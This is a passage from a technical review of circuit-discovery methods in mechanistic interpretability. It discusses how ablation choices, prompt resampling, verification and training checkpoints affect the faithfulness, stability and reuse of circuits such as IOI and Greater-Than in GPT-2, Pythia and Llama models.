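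Chen and colleagues did not analyse EAP-IG, but the same example suggests that it would find both kinds of gate. EAP-IG moves A and B together from 0 to 1. The OR output rises during the first half of this path and the AND output rises during the second, so with many steps the average slope for each input is 0.5 in both gates.

To test the classification on IOI in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same node. Removing two edges changed the KL divergence about as much as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this partly followed from the classification method, because they had classified edges as OR when the noising search left them out.

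In the IOI circuit, AND gates usually combined inputs from heads with different functions. The number of gates of each kind varied with the search method, so the proportions are weak evidence about the model itself. ACDC found similar numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while learned masks found mostly ADDER edges.

### Interaction effects in trained models

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the same difference without assuming clean logic gates. They define a component's interaction as its noising effect minus its denoising effect. This measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt.

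Both effects were measured for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. The corrupted prompts used new names and repeated none of them. The table gives each effect on the logit difference, with the head's rank in brackets.

| Head | Function | Denoising effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
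| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) |

Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run writes the correct name into the output. Removing it from the clean run has a smaller effect because other heads compensate. Pinning witnesses prevents this compensation. When measured by noising, head 9.6 even appears to hurt the model, so a search that ranks heads by signed effect would discard it, although it is one of the three original name movers.

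The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone does almost nothing, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for the other heads to act on. Removing one from the clean run has more effect, because it breaks a chain that the model is using. Neither the ranking from restoring heads nor the ranking from removing them is a suitable standard for the whole circuit.

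The size of the disagreement depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, but only 0.51 for IOI with new names and for Greater-Than. It fell further in larger versions of GPT-2, reaching 0.10 on Greater-Than in the XL model and 0.15 on IOI in the medium one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove a bound that helps to explain this:

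|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · maximum curvature,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component. Curvature measures how far the rest of the computation departs from a straight line. Similar prompts keep both changes small, and a linear computation has no curvature.

The directions can agree closely and still miss parts of the circuit. When the IOI corruption only swapped the two names, the correlation rose to 0.92, but noising ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26.

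Compiled models are a poor test of how well a method handles interactions. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench's collection, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on most of these programs and still fail on a trained model. These measurements covered the compiled programs, not the transformers trained from them for InterpBench.

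### Effects of patching several components

Even exact scores in both directions do not determine the effect of changing several components at once. In the Greater-Than circuit, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects, so each block partly compensates when the other is ablated. The original manual analysis had not tested combinations of these blocks.

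A similar effect may explain why ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model in Shi and colleagues' experiments. With corrupted inputs, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone, so ablating them too recovers about 1.1 of the loss.

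Testing every combination is impossible, and a single head's interaction only weakly predicts which combinations matter. Backup heads 10.10 and 10.1 had clearly negative interactions, as expected of redundant heads, but their noising effects hardly changed when all three name movers were ablated. Head 10.2 had an interaction of only −0.07, yet ablating the name movers raised its noising effect from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 had an interaction close to zero, but the same ablation changed it from hurting the model by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

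## Sensitivity to experimental choices and to new inputs

A circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, and the circuit itself depends on the prompts they use to find it. Both effects are large enough to change conclusions about well-known circuits.

### How the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that define an ablation test. Researchers choose how large the units are, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, which values to insert, and which token positions to insert them at. They also choose whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

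One study measured the effects of experimental choices by keeping the manual IOI circuit in GPT-2 small fixed and varying the test. Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by mean-ablating nodes and keeping each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Insert values from corrupted prompts instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes |
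| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the right answer second | Higher than for prompts that name it first |
| Average the percentages for single prompts | Much higher than the percentage computed from averages |

Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. Ablating edges while respecting token positions gave a median well above 100%, which is a concern because this test matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit most closely. Edge ablation is stricter in one respect, since it stops two heads in the circuit from communicating through a connection that the circuit leaves out. The score may still rise if some of those connections make the right answer less likely.

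The order of averaging and dividing matters because the model's logit difference between the right and wrong answers varies across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25 = 0.89, but the average of the two ratios is (0.75 + 2)/2 = 1.38.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. With edge ablation, the docstring circuit did much better when they inserted means than when they inserted corrupted values. The second circuit, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Ablating the whole model with means left an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing among the three possible sports. With corrupted prompts, accuracy was 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from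 a different sport, so patching inserted evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. The researchers who found the circuit were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the low score does not refute their claim.

### The ablation as part of the task

The choice of ablation also affects which circuit is correct. In one of the compiled Tracr models, which tracks the proportion of "x" tokens, an edge from the input to an attention head carries only token positions. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching in the edge's value from the corrupted prompt changes nothing. Zero ablation removes the position information and breaks the model. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under corrupted-input ablation.

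ACDC scored poorly on the two compiled models because Conmy and colleagues searched with corrupted inputs but compared the results with the circuits that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues compared against the circuits that corrupted-input ablation requires, edge-based versions of ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered them perfectly.

For IOI, the right choice of ablation depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Mean ablation over sentences with three different names preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Zero ablation also tests how the model determines that a name should come next, so scores from the two methods measure different things.

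The size threshold can have just as large an effect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports sparse feature circuits for sentences whose openings allow two readings. One circuit in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, and one in a Gemma model had 0.07. Lowering the threshold, which admits more features, brought faithfulness closer to 1, but not steadily, so the score at one threshold does not reliably predict the score at the next.

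### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much EAP-IG's circuits change with the data. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They varied the prompts in three ways:

- Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats. They did this 100 times and ran the whole search on each sample.
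- New datasets come from the same prompt generator.
- Paraphrasing changes the wording of the prompts.

The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either).

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
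| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The experimenters tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight pairings reached it. The circuits were less stable in Llama than in GPT-2 small, although two model families are too few to establish a trend with model size.

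Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. A bootstrap sample has fewer distinct prompts than the original dataset, which may explain part of the gap. But the circuits also differed greatly in quality. For IOI in Llama, the circuits' top prediction differed from the model's on 66% of prompts after bootstrap resampling and on only 15% with new datasets, so the two experiments may have differed in more than the choice of prompts.

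Changing the search settings also had a large effect. Seven versions of the search on Llama Instruct varied in the gradient method, the way scores were combined across prompts, and the ablation. On Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, but some of them had few edges in common. One pair, with 10 and 28 edges, shared only three.

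The IOI results from this comparison are harder to interpret because the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this small and inaccurate are weak evidence about the stability of larger, faithful ones. A single differing edge also lowers overlap more when circuits are small. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

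Part of the instability comes from the model itself. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates were less consistent, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average. Averaging over prompts should reduce this variation. If the standard deviation equals the average effect, the mean over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of that effect. But edges close to the cutoff can still enter or leave the circuit after a small change in their scores.

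The circuit found by the search also depends on the corrupted input. The experimenters created corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and the search selected different edges as they increased the noise. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2.

The circuits may still have a stable core. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found in GPT-2 small under different settings, 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of them, and the edge from MLP 10 to the output appeared in 91.5%. The overlap score counts every edge equally, so it does not show whether the edges that change are unimportant.

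### Several explanations for one behaviour

More data can reduce sampling noise, but it cannot single out one circuit if several fit the behaviour perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data would not determine it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuit explanations have this problem. They trained multilayer perceptrons on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

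One network computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations, meaning ways to describe its neurons as logic gates that together give the right output. The network was so small that many of the circuits must overlap heavily, so they are not 85 unrelated mechanisms.

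One circuit can have two interpretations. In a small example, two hidden neurons, p and q, feed an output that computes 3p − 4q.

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

In one reading, p is true when it is at least 1 and q is true when it is above 1. Then p means "at least one input is on", q means "both are on", and the output is "p but not q". In the other reading, p is true only at 2 and q is true when it is at least 0.5. Then p means "both are on", q means "at least one is on", and the output is "q but not p". Both readings predict every output correctly, although the neurons' roles are swapped.

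The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for parts of the network that behave like it. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched several parts of it.

These were toy networks, so the counts do not carry over to language models. Training on many tasks at once might rule out some explanations, while having more components should allow more of them. One response is to accept any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the behaviour. Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter criteria than matching outputs, such as tests of what each component represents.

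### Prompt variants of IOI

An explanation of a circuit also implies how the model should behave on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. According to the usual explanation of the IOI circuit, the model finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail.

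The DoubleIO version of the usual example is "John and Mary went to the store, John was happy. Mary gave a bottle to". Both names appear twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. TripleIO adds another sentence about John, so the right answer, John, is the most frequent name. Faithfulness, measured on 200 prompts of each kind, is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
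|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse on the new prompts, but the circuit did almost as well as before, and slightly better on TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The duplicate token and induction heads signal which name to avoid. In the circuit, only the second "Mary" can affect the output through these heads, because the search had discarded the equivalent paths from other tokens. Mean ablation therefore removes the signal that "John" is also repeated, leaving only the signal to avoid "Mary".

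The full model receives both signals. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends mainly to "Mary" in the circuit. The circuit's high accuracy on these prompts comes from the test procedure, not from how the model solves them.

The experimenters then searched for new circuits on the variants. Both new circuits used all the nodes of the original and added only edges from the extra name tokens. Edge overlap with the original was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The original search had therefore found components that the model uses more widely, but it left out edges that mattered on new prompts. The simple three-step algorithm was an incomplete explanation.

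### Failures hidden by averages

A circuit can also fail on individual prompts from the task used to find it. Miller and colleagues computed the IOI circuit's score for each prompt separately. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores are this extreme when the model barely prefers one name over the other. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%.

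When logit differences are averaged over prompts, cases where the circuit overshoots the full model can cancel cases where it falls short. KL divergence prevents this, but its average can still hide rare failures. If the divergence is 0.1 on 99.9% of prompts and 5 on the rest, the average is only about 0.105, even though the circuit fails seriously on a thousand of every million prompts.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such failures in the manual circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. For each task, they drew a million random pairs of clean and corrupted inputs and computed the KL divergence between the model and the circuit on each pair. For the ten pairs with the highest divergence, they compared the model's three most likely outputs with the circuit's.

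For all three circuits, the worst case was far worse than the average. The Greater-Than circuit had a much lower maximum divergence than the other two. The inputs were sampled at random from each task, so a deliberate search for prompts that make the circuit fail could find worse cases. Pairing inputs at random also tests the choice of corrupted input, since a circuit may match the model with one corrupted input and fail with another.

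### Provable guarantees

Testing more prompts cannot rule out failures on untested ones. Hadad and colleagues instead used neural network verification, which computes bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Their first guarantee is input robustness. If f_G is the network and f_C the circuit, it requires

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen examples.

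To check this, they connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For example, suppose a network computes 2x + 0.1y and the circuit keeps only 2x. A test at y = 0 shows no difference. If y can range from −1 to 1, the largest difference is 0.1, so the circuit passes for δ = 0.1 but not for any smaller tolerance.

They ran the same greedy search with two tests of faithfulness, one using sampled inputs and the other using the verifier. The table shows the share of circuits that were robust over the whole region and the average search time.

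| Image task | Sampled inputs | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5%, 0.23 seconds | 100%, 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2%, 0.31 seconds | 100%, 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6%, 0.11 seconds | 100%, 991 seconds |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5%, 0.01 seconds | 100%, 180 seconds |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger. For the digits, for example, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6. But the search took thousands of times longer.

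The second guarantee, patching robustness, requires the circuit to stay close to the network when the components outside it are set to any combination of values they could take over a region of inputs. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement in 33% to 63% of cases, compared with 100% for verified circuits.

Under certain conditions, the two guarantees together ensure that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues can then calculate a lower limit on circuit size from blocking sets, which are groups of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. If {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, every faithful circuit must contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit whose size equaled the lower limit, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

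These guarantees apply to small image networks and narrow regions around particular images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Language adds another difficulty because prompts consist of separate tokens, so a small region around a prompt's embeddings may contain no other real prompt. A guarantee over that region would then not cover any paraphrases.

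*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, covering changes to the dataset used for discovery. It uses randomised smoothing, which here means running discovery on many randomly altered copies of the dataset and keeping the most common decision about whether each component belongs in the circuit. If the runs agree often enough, that decision provably stays the same, at a chosen confidence level, for any dataset that differs from the original by up to a certain number of edits.

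Suppose each run uses a random tenth of the prompts and 95% of runs select a particular head. Replacing one prompt can affect at most 10% of runs. After four replacements, at least 55% of runs must still select the head, so the majority decision cannot change. With five, the guarantee no longer holds. This approach treats the discovery method as a black box, so it does not require a verifier that can handle the model. It guarantees stability but not correctness, since a biased search could make the same wrong decision on every sample.

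### Controls for a new circuit

Testing on held-out prompts is the simplest control, but putting new names in the old templates is not enough. The IOI circuit's problem with repeated names appeared only when the sentence structure changed. A held-out set should include new structures and paraphrases on which the full model still performs the task. Reporting the spread and the worst prompts alongside the average would reveal failures that cancel out in the average. Researchers should also repeat the test with another reasonable ablation and explain what each ablation removes.

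Researchers should repeat the whole search on each resampled dataset, because bootstrapping only the final score treats the circuit as fixed. With 100 resamples, they can report how often each edge appears and separate a stable core from edges that depend on the sample. They should also report how faithful the circuits are, since a method that always returns the same useless edges would have perfect overlap across resamples.

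Researchers should also compare the circuit with random circuits of equal size, as *MechRL* requires. A circuit drawn in the same way as 99 random ones would have a 1% chance of outscoring them all. The random circuits need to be connected. A hundred edges drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would rarely form a complete path from input to output, so almost any connected circuit would beat them. Building the random circuits from complete paths, with a similar number of edges in each layer, makes the comparison much harder to pass.

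## Shared components, training and scale, and search without a chosen task

Circuit studies usually examine one task in one fully trained model. If a model used different components for every task, explaining all of its tasks would be as much work as explaining the whole model. Circuits are more useful if their components recur across tasks and persist through further training.

### Heads shared by two tasks

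Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a coloured-objects task in GPT-2 medium. A typical coloured-objects prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour. They traced both circuits by hand with path patching, which changes a head's output only along the path to a chosen later component. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both.

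In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy a word from the prompt into the output. The circuits differ mainly in how the repetition guides the copying. In IOI, three S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, while in the coloured-objects task three "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour. When the experimenters stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

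The S-inhibition heads were also active on the coloured-objects task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

The intervention requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. The intervention is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, because two tasks can use the same head for different purposes. But changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, mostly by directly lowering the scores of the wrong colours, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on the link between S-inhibition heads and movers.

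### Consistency and specificity

High overlap between two circuits could also mean that some components are needed for almost every task. In May 2026, Li and Subramani tested this by comparing circuits for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a challenge set of school science questions. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B.

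For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores from EAP-IG or RelP. The task's circuit contains every node that appears in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. They then calculated three measures on the results:

- Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the accuracy after ablating a random control minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The control is meant to match the circuit in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks.
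- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the specificity gap is 2 points.

| Circuit | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
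|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, and neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, with some exceptions. For instance, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not reduce accuracy on that task.

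The larger units may have low specificity partly because of the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. With EAP-IG, nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 22/26 = 0.85 whatever the tasks are. Ablating most of the MLP blocks may also damage the model so badly that it no longer matters which blocks are chosen.

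The random controls are also imperfect for these circuits. By Li and Subramani's counts, every EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP blocks at this setting contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks. Too few blocks remain outside the circuit to form a control with the same number of MLP blocks, so the necessity of 0.56 may be too high. This problem does not affect the specificity gap, which does not use random controls.

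Li and Subramani also divided each pair of circuits into shared and unshared components, using only components that appeared for every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks' circuits, ablating the unshared components did about as much damage on different tasks as on their own, or more.

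In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads sent 76% of its attention from the last token to the marker that begins every text, so that head probably carries little task-specific information. Another attended to whatever mattered in the prompt, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Spectral Circuit Analysis, likewise found that early attention layers served many tasks, while late layers contained circuits shared only by related tasks.

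These results make shared components weaker evidence of a shared algorithm. They do not refute Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads and tested what the shared heads did. Merullo and colleagues also point out that the Greater-Than circuit shares almost no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so head circuits do not always overlap heavily.

### What low reuse means for small units

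Neurons may recur rarely because the prompts vary in content, even if the model processes them in the same way. A prompt about John and a prompt about Sarah could activate different neurons at each step of the same algorithm. Noise in the scores for single prompts would also reduce the measured reuse.

An experiment with sparse features in Gemma 2 2B supports the first explanation. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that appeared in the circuits of at least half the IOI prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each prompt, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

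Across the six tasks, feature circuits had a mean reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits in the same model. Most of the difference came from the addition task. The two kinds of circuit were about equally specific, but feature circuits were roughly a tenth the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Reuse remained higher for features than for neurons even with a dictionary four times as large.

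### Disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP

The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If the circuits in each pair were the same size, they would share about 37% and 72% of their components, respectively.

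The methods also selected different kinds of components. EAP-IG favoured MLP blocks and earlier layers. In the two Gemma models, its circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks, whereas RelP's circuits for IOI in the same models were mostly attention heads.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Li and Subramani set up the two methods. Their version of RelP freezes the attention weights, so it misses effects on where heads attend. It also takes its gradient on the corrupted prompt, so it estimates the effect of patching clean activations into the corrupted run, while EAP-IG uses the whole path between the prompts. Even accurate estimates could disagree, because the result of exact patching depends on whether clean activations are patched into the corrupted run or the reverse.

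The ablation results do not show which method is better. For heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG's circuits had much higher necessity, but the flawed controls make this difference hard to interpret. For neurons, the two methods' circuits had a low overlap (0.16) but almost the same necessity. Ablating different sets of neurons can therefore do similar damage, which is another reason not to treat one method's circuit as the mechanism. The main contrast between large and small units is better supported, because it appears with both methods.

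### Changes during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of models with 154 saved checkpoints each. They used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks, which were IOI, Greater-Than, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens.

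Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of training. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the model learned IOI. Larger models did not always learn faster. On IOI, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as fast as the one with 160 million, and more slowly than those in between.

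One possible explanation is the quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so they would learn the same skills at similar times. The random starting weights may not matter much either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at similar checkpoints in every Pythia-14M training run, though each run used a different random seed.

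The heads in a circuit kept changing after the model had learned the task, but its performance remained stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head (which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this function late in training, just as head 11.0 took it over.

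To find out whether the IOI algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first identified the heads performing each function at each checkpoint. They then used path patching to measure three steps:

1. How much of all heads' direct effect on the answer comes from name movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that is already strongly predicted.
2. How much of the earlier heads' effect on these heads comes from S-inhibition heads.
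3. How much of the earlier heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate token heads.

The first share stayed above 70% and the others were generally above 50%, with no sudden shifts when individual heads changed roles. The same description fitted larger models, with small differences. Pythia-160M, unlike the larger models, did not use duplicate token heads. Copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's logit, as the negative mover did in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the right name's logit instead.

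This is good evidence that the broad outline of the IOI algorithm persisted, but with a share of 50%, other mechanisms could have changed unnoticed. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one task and one model family, and more complex tasks might allow a wider range of solutions.

The circuits were less stable than the algorithm. Their nodes fluctuated most in the two smallest models, and the gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Circuits in larger models had more nodes, and average circuit size correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. Larger models also have more nodes to choose from, so their circuits do not necessarily make up a larger share of the model.

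### Declining reuse in OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani found what looks like the opposite trend in OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At ten checkpoints, they measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that appeared in the circuits for at least 95% of prompts. The 88.6% figure used a much looser threshold of 50%, so the numbers are not comparable.

| Task | Reuse after most of the decline |
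|---|---|
| IOI | 19–26% |
| Addition | 7–19% |
| Science and multiple-choice questions | 0–15% |
| Boolean logic | 0–7% |

Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, which partly overlaps with Pythia's training. The figures in the table cover the rest of the main training stage. A short final stage on selected data then raised reuse on multiple-choice questions to 30–33% and lowered it on IOI to 7%.

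The studies can both be right because they measured different things. Tigges and colleagues averaged over prompts and looked for heads with the same functions, even if the heads themselves had changed. Li and Subramani checked, one checkpoint at a time, whether the model used the same components for different prompts. A model could keep the broad IOI algorithm while relying on more varied components across prompts.

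For most tasks, the high early reuse is also weak evidence of a consistent mechanism. OLMo-2-1B was close to chance on addition, science questions and multiple choice for most of its training, so its early circuits for these tasks did not explain a working ability. The case is clearer for IOI, where the larger circuits, with 30% of the components, had a necessity of 0.50 to 0.70 from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but only 0.09 to 0.13 after the final stage.

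### One circuit for two mechanisms

If a model uses different components for different prompts within the same task, averaging scores across those prompts may combine several mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then must name what box D contains. The paper applied EAP-IG to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

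| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% in the addition circuit alone, and 55% in the entity-binding circuit alone. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that the model uses one mechanism for all the prompts.

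The experimenters then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They tested pairs of circuits on each other's prompts and counted a transfer as failed only if the drop in faithfulness exceeded an estimate of random variation.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
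|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. One circuit, found on prompts about the first object in a list, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

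The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. A one-way failure may mean only that one circuit lacks a few edges, as the original IOI circuit did on Nainani and colleagues' variants. Edge overlap did not distinguish well between one-way pairs (median 0.55) and pairs that transferred both ways (median 0.54).

### Grouping prompts before the search

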